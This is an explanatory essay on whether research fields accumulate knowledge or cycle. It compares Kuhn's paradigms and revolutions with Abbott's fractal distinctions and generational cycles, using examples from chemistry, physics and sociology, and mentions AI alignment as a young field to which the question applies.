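# Do technical research fields accumulate knowledge or repeat old disputes? Abbott's cycles, Kuhn's revolutions and AI alignment

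## How do Kuhn and Abbott say research fields change?

Historians, philosophers and sociologists of science have long disagreed about how research fields change. In the everyday picture, fields grow steadily as researchers test conjectures and keep the ones that survive, adding to a stock of facts, theories and methods that each generation hands to the next. *Methods of Discovery* (Abbott, 2004), a handbook on finding new ideas in social science, calls this the big-edifice model, which pictures science as a brick building that goes up bit by bit on a firm foundation. A field that grows this way makes cumulative progress, meaning that later work keeps and extends most of what earlier work established. In cycling, the opposite extreme, a field abandons positions that nobody has refuted and later returns to them without having much improved them. The question of which pattern a field follows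 applies to old disciplines such as sociology and to young technical fields such as AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), who trained as a physicist and became a historian and philosopher of science, described fields that accumulate knowledge within a shared framework for long periods, until an occasional upheaval replaces the framework. Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, described disciplines that repeatedly return to the same few oppositions under new names.

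### Kuhn's stages

Kuhn came to his central idea, the paradigm, through a year he spent at a research centre for the behavioural sciences in 1958–59. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he recalls being struck by how openly the social scientists there disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, but they seldom fought over them. He explained the difference by arguing that natural scientists usually share a paradigm.

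Kuhn uses the word "paradigm" in a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, a paradigm is the set of shared concepts, methods, model solutions and standards that guide a field. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete achievement that other researchers imitate, such as Antoine Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Thomas Kuhn* treats the narrow sense as more fundamental. A solved problem brings together a theory, a procedure, an instrument and a vocabulary, so researchers who agree that the solution is a great one come to agree on those too.

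A field that has not yet agreed on a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic, and its researchers are divided into schools. Kuhn's best-known example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by rubbing as the basic phenomena, and explained repulsion as some kind of mechanical rebound. Another group held attraction and repulsion to be equally basic. Neither could explain much about conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction well but made attraction and repulsion hard to account for. Kuhn found much the same in the study of light before Newton. Because no writer could take a common body of belief for granted, each one rebuilt the subject from its foundations, picked the observations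 that suited him, and argued with the other schools as much as he studied nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists who made real discoveries, but he calls the sum of their efforts "something less than science".

The schools give way when one of them achieves something impressive enough to attract most of the next generation, as the fluid school did in electricity. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it. Several experimenters tried this in the 1740s and came upon the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his version of the fluid theory and made that theory the field's first paradigm. Franklin never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. On Kuhn's view this is normal, since a theory must look better than its competitors to become a paradigm, but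 no theory has ever covered all the facts. The older schools then fade as some of their members convert and the profession stops reading the rest. The Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself, as Franklin put it, "the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

Normal science follows, in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted paradigm. Kuhn compares this work to crosswords and chess problems because the solver assumes that a solution exists, knows roughly what it will look like, and expects success to depend mainly on skill. Researchers use the model achievement to choose puzzles, decide how to attack them, and judge the answers, but they don't try to test the paradigm itself. They no longer have to argue from first principles, because textbooks do that for them, and they write short articles for colleagues instead of books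 that any interested person could read. They build special equipment and study a few selected phenomena in far more detail than the earlier schools did. During these periods results accumulate, much as people usually imagine they do in science.

Eventually an anomaly turns up, a result that the current paradigm cannot explain. Kuhn argues that the narrowness of normal science makes anomalies visible, because only a researcher who knows precisely what to expect can tell that something has gone wrong. One anomaly rarely does much harm. Researchers set it aside, blame the measurement, or adjust the theory a little. They begin to lose confidence in the paradigm when stubborn anomalies accumulate, especially when these disrupt daily work, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone uses. If enough researchers lose confidence, the field is in crisis.

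Chemistry in the 1770s shows the last stages in order. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that bodies supposedly gave off as they burned. Two lines of ordinary work made this theory hard to sustain. One was the study of gases. Nearly all chemists believed that air was the only gas until 1756, when Joseph Black showed that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) differed consistently from common air. Black's successors all accepted phlogiston and used it to design their experiments, but they produced such a variety of gases that they could no longer apply the theory consistently.

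The other line of work concerned weight. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, which is hard to explain if roasting drives phlogiston out of them. Earlier generations saw no problem, since a reaction that changes a body's colour and texture might also change its weight. But as chemists absorbed Newton's theory of gravity, they came to insist that more weight must mean more matter. They also kept finding new cases of weight gain as they used the balance more and captured the gases from their reactions. They patched the theory by suggesting that phlogiston might have negative weight, or that particles of fire might enter the metal as the phlogiston left. Kuhn writes that by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases. He regards having so many versions of a theory as a standard symptom of crisis,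 and notes that research in a crisis begins to look like the quarrels of the pre-paradigm schools.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury and identified it as nitrous oxide. The next year, after further tests, he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston. Lavoisier worked on the same gas. He had suspected since 1772 that burning bodies take something up from the atmosphere, and by 1777 he had concluded that what they take up was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of air. He built the oxygen theory of combustion on that conclusion, and the theory became central to a new chemistry. Priestley never accepted it. Kuhn's explanation is that Lavoisier could see what the gas was and Priestley could not because seeing it required a different paradigm.

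Kuhn calls this replacement of one paradigm by another a revolution. No rule determines how much weight an anomaly should carry, so competent people can disagree throughout the contest. To succeed, a new paradigm has to solve most of the problems that caused the crisis and keep much of the old paradigm's power to solve problems, though some earlier explanations may be lost. Normal science then resumes with new puzzles and, in time, new anomalies. Physicists have gone through this process more than once with light, which their textbooks described as particles in the eighteenth century, waves in the nineteenth and photons in the twentieth. Kuhn thought that mature sciences usually develop through such a succession of paradigms. He also admitted that his division between the periods before and after a field's first paradigm was too schematic, since each of the early schools has something much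 like a paradigm of its own. He left open which parts of social science had acquired a shared paradigm.

### Abbott's fractal distinctions

Abbott's account starts with social science. Abbott (2000), in *Chaos of Disciplines*, set out the model at book length, and Abbott (2016), in the paper *Después de Chaos* ("After Chaos"), restates the book's first chapter and adds some later ideas. His practical aim was to end a kind of argument that he found mostly useless. Sociologists in the late twentieth century kept debating positivism against interpretation, or narrative against analysis. Roughly, positivists want to measure social life and find general regularities in it, while interpretivists want to understand what it means to the people living it. Abbott thought the debates went nowhere because the parties were talking past each other. One person could call a piece of work positivist, another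 could call it interpretive, and both could be right.

Abbott's explanation uses the fractal, a geometric shape that resembles itself at many scales. Each frond of a fern is a small copy of the fern, and each part of the frond is a smaller copy again. A mathematical example is the pattern made by deleting the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Someone shown a section of this pattern without its scale cannot tell whether it is the whole line or a tiny piece of it.

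A fractal distinction is an opposition that reappears within each of its own sides. The standard example is quantitative versus qualitative research. Quantitative research includes statistical models that estimate how much each cause contributes to an outcome, which are fully quantitative. It also includes techniques such as clustering, which sorts cases into groups by similarity. Clustering uses numbers, but its purpose is to describe, and in that respect it is the qualitative part of quantitative research. Qualitative research divides in the same way. Some qualitative researchers code and index cultural material, which amounts to formally measuring culture. Others do purely interpretive ethnography, living among the people they study and trying to understand how those people see things.

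The division between positivists and interpretivists appears again within each group. Abbott points out in his handbook that some survey researchers worry a great deal about how respondents understand a question, while others trust that misunderstandings are random errors that will average out. So the supposed positivists include interpretivists. Among ethnographers, some index their field notes and build hypotheses from the patterns of codes, while others consider how a particular word works in a particular sentence. The survey researchers who trust errors to average out may have more in common with the ethnographers who code their notes than with the other survey researchers.

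That last observation means that the positions in the model do not lie along a line from very quantitative to very qualitative. Abbott's clearest illustration is the border between history and sociology. Historians originally used narrative to study single events, while sociologists looked for causes and general rules. Then some historians took up causal methods, and later some sociologists took up narrative ones. The narrative sociologists ended up closer in method to mainstream historians than to most sociologists, and the causal historians ended up closer to quantitative social science than to most historians. Yet each group still identified with its original discipline.

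Labels of this sort therefore work like kinship terms. A listener can't tell who a "cousin" is without knowing whose cousin is meant, and learns little from "positivist" without knowing whom the speaker is contrasting the positivist with. Abbott thinks this is useful because any two social scientists, however far apart, can use a few simple oppositions to work out quickly where they stand relative to each other. But it also causes endless misunderstanding and leaves some room for misleading tactics. A debater who wants to absorb an opponent's position can go back to an intellectual ancestor they share and present his own view as the rightful heir. One who wants to look original can ignore the wider family and exaggerate a disagreement with a close intellectual relative.

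### The cycle in time

To explain how these positions change over time, Abbott contrasts two ways in which a field can divide. One is differentiation, in which a field grows by splitting into specialties that do not fight over the same ground. Biology split into evolution, ecology, genetics, microbiology and other specialties, and genetics then produced molecular genetics, but all of them remained recognisably biology. Differentiation needs a steady inflow of money and posts, so that a new specialty can grow without taking anything from an old one.

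When resources are scarce, Abbott expects the other kind. The two sides of an opposition, A and B, split and fight, and B loses. Somebody still has to deal with the topics and approaches that B looked after, so the winners take them over. This is absorption, which Abbott pictures as mapping B back onto A. The winning camp now contains people who do A in the old way and people who in effect do B, although all of them still think of themselves as really A. The opposition now exists within the winning camp, and the next fight can start. Sometimes the B wing wins that fight, and then it absorbs A's concerns in turn.

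Abbott's example comes from American sociology. Its dominant figure in the middle of the twentieth century was Talcott Parsons, who explained social behaviour by norms, the norms by values, and the values by still more general values. Critics called this consensus theory because it held that shared commitments keep a society together. Abbott notes that Parsons had great difficulty with social change, which his system could treat only as a local breakdown in which some event escaped the norms. Conflict theorists instead saw social life as a struggle between groups. Several of the historical sociologists who challenged Parsons assumed that change is constant and looked for regularities in it, which gave them much better accounts of revolutions and social movements. Abbott adds that they should then have explained stability, but mostly forgot to.

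During the 1970s the conflict theorists defeated the consensus theorists. While the dispute lasted, they had found it easy to reject the idea of institutions, which seemed to stand for an unthinking faith in stability and agreed norms. They then faced economists who used rational choice theory, which explains social outcomes by individuals pursuing their own interests. These economists held that society does not exist as a level of its own and is only a by-product of how individuals behave in markets. To answer them, a sociologist has to argue that institutions are real and that social arrangements last. The conflict theorists had to make that argument because no one else in sociology was left to make it, and this put them on the consensus side of the wider contrast between sociology and economics. Lybeck retells the episode in *The University Revolution* (2021), a study of how modern universities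 developed, and says more bluntly that once rational-choice individualists had outflanked the conflict theorists, they had to defend the concern with norms that they had originally rejected.

The winners approached Parsons's problem from their own side and in their own vocabulary, rather than going back to him and conceding that he had been right. In the process, words such as "institution" changed meaning. Abbott says that terms like "culture" and "attitude" have shifted just as far over fairly short periods, and he thinks the reason is the same.

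In one complete step of this kind, a group splits from the orthodoxy, the two sides come into conflict, one wins, and the winner takes over the loser's concerns. Abbott calls this a generational paradigm because its timing tends to follow academic generations. The founders write interesting and unconventional work. The people after them consolidate it in systematic treatises and train the first graduate students in it. As the approach spreads to more subjects, its contrast with what came before blurs, and it usually drifts into an eclectic middle position. This happened to labelling theory, which explained deviance by the way others classify people as deviant. In a few approaches, adherents instead keep splitting towards the extreme and end up as small sects, which Abbott calls fractionation. The several varieties of academic Marxism in late twentieth-century America are an example.

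Abbott also finds circularity in disputes over research methods, which he compares to rock, paper, scissors. Suppose an ethnographer collects the myths of the Bella Coola, a people of western Canada, and concludes that the myths are a way of talking about the clans. A statistical researcher codes the myths of dozens of societies, shows that descent rules and contact with the West predict what kind of myths a society has, and so reduces the ethnography to one data point. Then a historian finds that people produced many of the myths and artefacts for visiting anthropologists and museum collectors, in which case the coded data describe something that never existed. Another ethnographer objects that the historian has overlooked how inventively such societies rework whatever contact brings them, which returns the argument to ethnography. Each critic has a point, but each wins by treating a different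 thing as most important: first generality, then historical accuracy, then people's power to reinterpret their world. Because there is no agreed ranking of these, Abbott thinks no method is better overall. He still finds such criticism useful because it has started whole new literatures, including history written with statistical methods.

### Careers, new names and rediscovery

Abbott attributes much of this repetition to academic careers. When universities stop expanding, it becomes harder to advance and novelty, "real or imagined", is rewarded more. A young researcher can earn little credit by joining a school of thought whose leaders have already made the main contributions. There is more room on the opposite side of the old distinction, where nobody is working, or nobody seems to be.

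Schools also come under pressure as they age. Members soon use up the facts that fit the approach well. More cautious recruits then apply it mechanically to new material, while bolder ones take it to cases that strain its assumptions, add complications, or loosen the assumptions to cover more ground. Abbott reports limited evidence that quantitative literatures add more variables to once simple and decisive equations as they age. These changes turn a sharp claim into a theory of a bit of everything, and ambitious newcomers join the opposition. Lybeck quotes a sentence from *Chaos of Disciplines* in which the young "build their careers on forgetting and rediscovery", while the middle-aged see the common sense of their student days return as brilliant new insight.

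Abbott also explains why the disciplines themselves survive these changes. An American academic belongs both to a university department and to a national discipline, which is mainly a labour market made up of such departments. Undergraduates also choose their main subject by discipline. A university might close one department but could hardly run without any. So the ideas inside sociology can change completely every generation without putting sociology at risk, and no outside pressure forces the field to settle its arguments to survive.

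The cycle also depends on people not noticing it, and new names help to hide it. Each time the winning side absorbs the loser's ideas, it restates them in its own language. A student who learns only that language will not find the earlier work by searching for it, and may not recognise it when they come across it. Abbott lists ideas that sociologists have repeatedly forgotten, or let sink into routine, and then rediscovered: that people construct social reality between them, that researchers are part of what they study, and that social position shapes what people think. The rediscovery often comes soon enough for older colleagues to recognise the idea, with some amusement, from its earlier version. Titles of the form "bringing X back in" are so common that Abbott treats them as evidence of this rediscovery.

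Rediscovery is never exact, however. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann wrote about "symbolic universes" and drew on the philosophy of lived experience. Michel Foucault's followers later covered related ground under the name "discourse", but they drew on literary theory, which subtly changed the idea. The pattern is still a cycle because the earlier results were lost or ignored rather than refuted. Abbott says sociologists today are arguing over old questions, such as whether inequality is growing, with methods and theories that have new names but are mostly rediscovered.

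The model leaves room for novelty. In practice, a researcher who favours measurement will usually also favour analysis over narrative, individuals over groups, and general knowledge over local knowledge. When everyone combines these choices in the same way, half a dozen distinctions become one, and most of the possible ways of studying society go unexplored. Abbott counts it as a true advance when someone breaks up the usual combination. His example is John Mohr, who with others used formal and essentially positivist methods to analyse cultural symbols, until then the interpretivists' territory. The old dispute then resumed. Interpretivists found the notion of culture in the computer analysis of texts that followed hopelessly thin, because it seemed to them to treat words and meanings as the same thing.

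Abbott based the model on the social sciences. He believes self-similar patterns are common in social life, and some chapters of *Chaos of Disciplines* go beyond universities, but the book's detailed cases of intellectual change are research on stress, social construction and history. He uses the natural sciences mainly as a contrast, because he thinks their theories fit together in a way that the general frameworks of social science do not.

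## How can a cycle be told apart from a revolution?

Someone who joined a field in the middle of an upheaval could easily mistake a cycle for a revolution. In both, mostly the young switch sides, and some of their elders never do. Kuhn quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die, which would apply equally well to Abbott's sociologists. In both, the two camps also talk past each other because they use the same words in different senses, and the winners write the field's history. Kuhn points out that the winners will hardly describe the outcome as anything less than progress, since that would mean admitting that their opponents had been right. They also train the next generation, from textbooks that make the past look like steady progress toward the present. Researchers' sense that their field is advancing is therefore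 weak evidence for either pattern.

The two models differ more clearly over what sets off the change and what the field can do once things have settled.

| | Revolution (Kuhn) | Cycle (Abbott) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers change | Anomalies that resist every attempt at a solution, until researchers lose confidence in the paradigm | Career incentives: the current approach has run out of easy results, and newcomers earn more credit on the opposite side |
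| What happens to the losing side | Most members convert, the rest retire or die, and the profession stops reading their work | The winners take over its topics and methods and restate them in their own vocabulary |
| What the field forgets | Explanations and questions that the new standards no longer demand | Results and ideas that nobody refuted |
| Whether old positions return | Sometimes, with new methods that can answer the old question | Regularly, under new names and without much improvement |
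| Whether problem-solving power grows | Yes, over the long run and despite some losses | Within each generational paradigm, but much of the gain later dissolves |

The first row is hard to use because a historian can usually find both an unsolved problem and an ambitious newcomer. Kuhn says that new paradigms, too, tend to come from someone young or new to the field. The conflict theorists in American sociology had career reasons to attack Talcott Parsons, but his difficulty explaining social change was also a real anomaly. From the trigger alone, the episode could be a revolution. It looks like a cycle because the winners later had to take up the concern with institutions that they had rejected. Most cases depend on the last row, and using it requires some idea of what it means for a field to gain problem-solving power.

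### What a revolution gains and loses

A new paradigm keeps much of the old one's problem-solving power because, as Kuhn argues, scientists are reluctant to reopen problems they have already solved. But it usually loses some of the old paradigm's explanations, and philosophers call each of these a Kuhn loss.

Chemistry supplies the standard example. Before Lavoisier, chemists were supposed to explain the qualities of substances, such as why some are acidic and others metallic, by a small number of "principles" that the substances contained. One of these, phlogiston, explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, because each metal was thought to be a different earth combined with the same phlogiston. Lavoisier's reform eliminated the principles and, with them, this explanation. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists no longer faulted a theory for failing to explain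 the qualities of compounds. In the twentieth century, quantum mechanics allowed them to take up such questions again, and they now explain the colour of a substance, or whether it is solid or liquid, with great success.

Physicists have gone back and forth over gravity in a similar way. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers had rejected the medieval habit of explaining a thing's behaviour by its inner nature, which Molière mocked through a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The philosophers wanted explanations in terms of small particles that act on one another only by contact. Newton's gravity, an attraction between bodies at any distance, looked to them like another sleep-inducing power. Newton himself tried hard to find a mechanism for it, and many others rejected his theory because it had none. By the middle of the eighteenth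 century, almost everyone had given up the search and accepted that matter simply attracts matter.

Kuhn calls this a genuine reversion to the older standard but denies that it was a step backwards. The reversion let electricians study attraction at a distance as a subject in its own right, and in doing so they recognised that a charged body can charge another without touching it. Franklin needed that effect to explain the Leyden jar. Einstein later explained gravitational attraction, which in this one respect brought physics back closer to the standards of Newton's predecessors.

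The return of an old position is poor evidence of cycling unless the field has also lost what it learned in between. Physicists returned to an earlier answer on whether a theory of motion must explain attraction, but they could predict much more after each change of standard, and they kept that ability when the standard changed again.

Kuhn offers a rough test in the postscript he wrote in 1969 for the book's second edition. He imagines the sciences as a tree whose branches are specialties, and picks two theories on the same line of descent, not too near the trunk. He thinks an uncommitted observer could consistently tell which theory came later by comparing how accurately each one predicts, especially in numbers, how many different problems it solves, and how far its subject matter has moved from everyday concerns. If the observer can do this, scientific development runs in one direction.

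Sociology as Abbott describes it should do worse on such a test. Suppose the observer reads two defences, written forty years apart, of the view that shared norms hold societies together. The observer could identify the later one by its newer data and statistics. But if an editor removed those and disguised the vocabulary, the observer should, on Abbott's account, have little evidence of which came first.

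Kuhn's idea of progress is also narrower than the usual one. He thinks a science will keep solving more problems, and more precisely, but that it may grow deeper without growing broader, because revolutions often narrow a field's concerns. He does not think that successive theories come closer to the truth about what exists. He has no doubt that Einstein's mechanics solves puzzles better than Newton's, and Newton's better than Aristotle's, but he finds Einstein's general relativity closer in some important respects to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. He compares scientific progress to Darwinian evolution, in which organisms become more specialised without approaching any goal.

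### Who decides what counts as a solution?

An objection to this account comes from Kuhn's own book. If supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them, there is no common list of problems on which to compare the paradigms. Kuhn calls such paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they lack a shared measure. Descartes's followers thought a theory of motion had to explain the cause of gravity. Newton's followers came to think it didn't, so they did not see the lack of an explanation as a failure.

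Even when both sides use the same words, they may mean different things by them. Kuhn gives the example of mass, which is always conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's. He therefore rejects the common view among physicists that Newton's laws are a special case of Einstein's, valid at low speeds. If they were, the change from one theory to the other would be plain accumulation. Assuming low speeds produces equations that look like Newton's, but their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities.

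Critics concluded that Kuhn had portrayed science as irrational. As he summarises the charge in his 1969 postscript, they took him to believe that rival scientists cannot communicate at all, have no good reasons to offer each other, and choose theories on personal and subjective grounds. Others called him a relativist because his account seemed to leave the winning side as the only judge of whether it had made progress.

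Kuhn replies that he had made a much more ordinary point. A debate between paradigms cannot take the form of a mathematical proof, because the parties disagree about the premises. They can still have good reasons, including the ones philosophers usually list, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness. But these reasons work as values, which two people can share and still weigh differently, so no formula forces everyone to the same choice. The rivals also share an everyday language and most of a scientific one, so they can find the words that cause misunderstanding and learn to translate them. On relativism, he answers that when scientists' values conflict, they give most weight to the demonstrated ability to set up and solve puzzles about nature. A community with that priority will behave very differently from one without it, and its later theories will be better at solving puzzles.

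This answers the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't fully restore the common list. Kuhn admits that puzzle-solving ability is "equivocal in application", and two scientists who both prize it may reach different judgements. His criterion works best in hindsight, for theories that lie far apart. When scientists are still choosing between theories, it settles some disputes much faster than others. Neither Priestley's theory of combustion nor Lavoisier's agreed exactly with the observations, but few chemists needed more than a decade to decide that Lavoisier's fitted better. Copernicus's astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it won few converts for almost a century after his death.

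Other critics think Kuhn exaggerated the gap. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reviews several decades of these objections. The philosopher Dudley Shapere, for instance, argued that scientists usually keep much of their language and many of their methods through a transition. Others pointed out that rival paradigms often coexist for long periods and that old theories survive in modified form. To the extent that these critics are right, the two sides' scores are easier to compare.

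### Judging a field that does not cumulate

Abbott faces a different difficulty. If a field as a whole does not accumulate knowledge, it is unclear what would count as doing well. He does accept that some parts accumulate, and he divides social science into three layers. The bottom layer consists of plain recorded facts, such as births, deaths and financial transactions, which accumulate easily. The middle layer consists of the generational paradigms, which make real advances for a while and then break down. The top layer consists of a few very general ways of thinking about social life, for example that it is only the sum of what individuals do, or that it consists of conflict between groups. Each of these ways of thinking has supported a long and rich tradition of research, and none has decisively refuted the others.

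Kuhn had noticed something similar about philosophy. People who complain that it makes no progress, he writes, mean that there are still Aristotelians, not that Aristotelianism has failed to progress. The schools advance, but outsiders see no advance in the field because each school keeps questioning the others' foundations.

For the top layer Abbott proposes four criteria:

- **Plurality.** Having more ways of knowing a given subject is better than having fewer.
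- **Plenitude.** Researchers should fill the space of possible approaches as richly as they can, including combinations that nobody usually makes.
- **Bounded recurrence time.** No sizeable part of that space should stay empty for long. Abbott would not want individualist explanations to triumph so completely that conflict theory vanished for years.
- **Rigour.** Researchers should hold their work to publicly agreed standards, although that agreement is never absolute.

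By these criteria, going back to an old idea can be healthy if the idea was useful and nobody showed it to be wrong, because reviving it helps the field see what it missed while the idea was out of fashion. Abbott says he knows of no earlier version of social science's general frameworks that certainly has nothing left to offer. The same cannot be true of every abandoned idea in every field. Chemists have left phlogiston alone for two centuries because it was refuted, so its long recurrence time is no reason to criticise them.

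Abbott's criteria also conflict with Kuhn's. Abbott wants a field to keep several approaches in use at once, whereas Kuhn thinks a mature science solves problems so quickly partly because it has few competing schools. Kuhn's advice is better for a field where one framework can take over the others' successes, since keeping the rivals going takes effort and gains little. Where no framework can do that, Abbott's advice is better, because a field with a single winner would permanently miss things the other approaches could explain.

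The first three of Abbott's criteria do not measure how much a field has learned. A field that revived each approach promptly, but forgot its results each time it moved on, would still satisfy bounded recurrence time. Only the criterion of rigour would rule it out. Abbott elsewhere describes science as a conversation between rigour and imagination, in which imagination proposes and rigour evaluates, but in his 2016 paper he says he has not yet fully set out the criteria for rigour.

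### An illustration: counting solved puzzles

In this invented example, each letter stands for a puzzle that a field can solve. The first field starts with a paradigm that solves {a, b, c, d} and replaces it with one that solves {a, b, c, e, f}. It keeps three of its four solutions, so its retention is 3/4. It loses d, gains e and f, and goes from four solved puzzles to five, which makes this a small revolution with one Kuhn loss.

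The second field starts with {a, b, c}, moves to {b, d, e}, and then returns to {a, b, c}. It keeps only one solution in three at each step, and the total never rises above three. Comparing only the first and last sets gives a retention of 3/3, which might make the field look stable. The losses only show up when the last set is compared with every puzzle the field has ever solved. The second field can now solve three of the five puzzles it has ever solved, while the first can solve five of six.

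A field can also recover its old solutions without giving up the new ones, as the second field would have done if it had moved from {b, d, e} to {a, b, c, d, e}. Chemists did roughly this when they began to explain the qualities of substances again while keeping what they had learned from Lavoisier about weights and gases. Under Abbott's plurality, two schools working side by side, one on {a, b, c} and the other on {b, d, e}, can solve all five puzzles between them even if no single framework can.

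Real puzzles do not come in countable units, however, so two people can count them differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a defender of the first field's old paradigm insists that d is five separate puzzles. The old paradigm then solved eight and the new one solves five, retention falls to 3/8, and the revolution becomes a net loss. A supporter of the new paradigm may answer that d was never a legitimate question, as Newton's followers eventually said about the cause of gravity. Without d, retention rises to 3/3. Even if the two agreed on the list, they might give its items different weights, and Kuhn says that debates between paradigms always involve the question of which problems it is more important to have solved.

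The result of a count also depends on when it is made, because a new paradigm may do badly at first. For some years the wave theory of light was less successful than the particle theory at explaining polarisation, one of the main problems that had caused the crisis in optics. Early quantum theory won over many physicists by its striking numerical accuracy, although Kuhn thinks that for physics as a whole it created many more problems than it solved. A simple count of solutions would also miss that accuracy, because a rough solution counts as much as a very precise one.

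Another view, which Newig and colleagues associate with Alexander Bird, is that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, meaning justified true beliefs. On this view, chemists lost no knowledge when they gave up the phlogiston explanation of why metals are alike, because phlogiston doesn't exist and so the explanation was never knowledge. Giving it up was a loss only for those who, like Kuhn, count a puzzle as solved when the community of the time accepted the solution.

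A computer can count citations, but the counts may make a cycle look like a revolution. The CD index scores each paper between −1 and +1. The score is high if later authors cite the paper without also citing the work it built on, which supposedly shows that it made the older work obsolete. Newig and colleagues object that a high score may instead reflect pseudo-novelty or a fragmented field, especially in social science. If, as in Abbott's cycle, someone renames a forgotten idea and later authors cite only the new version, the rediscovery will score as a break with the past.

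The most reliable comparisons use puzzles that both sides describe in the same terms. Kuhn says that a new school can usually produce a few such results from the start, which its rivals understand but cannot explain. For example, Siméon Poisson, an opponent of the wave theory of light, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Augustin Fresnel then demonstrated the spot, which opponents could see without accepting the theory's vocabulary, and French resistance collapsed almost at once.

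## Why might strong tests stop a field from cycling?

Fresnel's bright spot settled an argument because physicists on both sides could see it. On Abbott's account, social scientists have never settled their most general disagreements this way, and he thinks this separates their disciplines from the natural sciences. The obvious explanation is that natural scientists get better empirical feedback, meaning evidence from experiments, benchmarks or use that can expose a wrong claim or design soon enough to change what researchers do. If so, the cycle should be weak wherever tests are strict and quick, including in engineering. But sociologists of science have also credited this difference to instruments, a stable subject matter and money, and if one of those is the main cause, strict tests would matter much less.

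### Where Abbott's model stops

The cycle depends on how the three layers of social science connect. Abbott calls the recorded facts in the bottom layer Rankean, after the historian Leopold von Ranke. He contrasts them with the morale of an army or the number of amateur painters, which are much harder to treat as given. He admits, though, that even a record of births depends on somebody's definitions.

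A generational paradigm, in the middle layer, starts from a general framework and a set of facts that suits it. Conflict theory, for example, started with revolutions and social movements. Such a paradigm usually dissolves once its followers have used up those facts, but this can take longer than a generation. Abbott says academic feminism has kept considerable continuity, although a recent "third wave" wants to push aside the feminists of the 1970s.

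The general frameworks at the top are more like axioms than findings. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, started from the axiom that society is a reality in its own right, and many economists start from the opposite one. A researcher whose first theory fails can build another from the same axiom, so the failure does not refute the framework. When a generational paradigm runs out of easy results, ambitious newcomers can therefore move to the opposite framework. If somebody had refuted that framework, they would not have it as an alternative.

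Abbott says that natural scientists, by contrast, arrange their theories in a hierarchy, in which general theories contain narrower ones, which in turn cover the facts. The philosopher William Whewell described this arrangement in the mid-nineteenth century. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, covers both the orbits of the planets and the tides, which people had studied separately. Anyone who wanted to bring back an older general theory would have to account for everything that Newton's covers, a requirement that a sociologist returning to Durkheim doesn't face.

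Abbott makes this exception cautiously. He says that the hierarchy is central to the ideology of science, though not necessarily to most scientific practice, and he allows for Kuhn losses. He asserts the contrast without case studies like those he made of social science. It is also unclear whether the exception covers technical fields. Like physicists, engineers may have very strict tests, but like sociologists, they may have no general theory for their results to fit into.

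### Instruments that keep producing new phenomena

The sociologist Randall Collins proposed a different explanation in 1994. He argued that observation and experiment cannot explain why the natural sciences reach agreement quickly, because people did empirical research on nature long before the seventeenth century without doing so. He thought the difference was that researchers in that century began to inherit instruments, modify them and see what the modified versions would do. Collins called these lines of instruments genealogies of research technology, because each instrument descended from earlier ones. Newer instruments kept revealing things that nobody had seen before.

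*Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) explains how this produces agreement. Once new phenomena are easy to find, scientists get a lot of credit from colleagues for new discoveries and little for contesting old ones, so they stop arguing about earlier results. In Kuhn's account, agreement on a paradigm comes first and makes rapid discovery possible. Collins thought that agreement and rapid discovery encourage each other.

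In Collins's mechanism, as in Abbott's, young researchers look for work that will get them noticed. Sociologists find it on the neglected side of an old opposition, while physicists find it by making observations with a new detector. If Collins is right, a field should cycle less while its instruments keep improving. When a line of instruments stops revealing anything new, old disputes should revive, even if the field's tests are as strict as ever. A social science that acquired a line of improving instruments should also begin to accumulate results. Collins thought this was possible in microsociology, the close study of face-to-face interaction, and through artificial intelligence.

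The chemistry of the 1770s supports part of this. Chemists kept finding new gases with their collection methods, whatever they believed about phlogiston. But at first the new gases led only to more versions of the phlogiston theory. The supply of new phenomena explains why chemists could not go on as before, but not why they settled on the oxygen theory.

Collins's mechanism also has a weakness, because a steady supply of discoveries might only postpone a dispute's return. If scientists drop a dispute because nobody gets credit for pursuing it, they may leave the losing position unrefuted. In Abbott's cycle, later researchers revive positions that were abandoned but never refuted.

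In some experimental fields, the equipment also helps researchers agree before there is a result. Knorr-Cetina's *How Superorganisms Change* describes this among high-energy physicists, who study particles with very large machines. They reach much of their agreement early, when they fix the technology and select the groups that will take part. The rest of the field then cannot ignore the result, whether it is positive or negative. This prevents physicists from deciding after seeing a result that the study measured the wrong thing, as sociologists often can.

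The philosopher Michael Strevens emphasizes rules of argument. In *Baconian Convergence*, he argues that scientists' agreement on procedure leads to discovery, and that an "iron rule" enforces this agreement. The rule requires scientists who disagree about almost everything else to settle their differences in print by empirical tests. In a field with old equipment but strict rules of argument, Strevens would still expect members to converge as evidence comes in, while Collins would expect them to drift back to old quarrels.

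### An agreed core behind a disputed frontier

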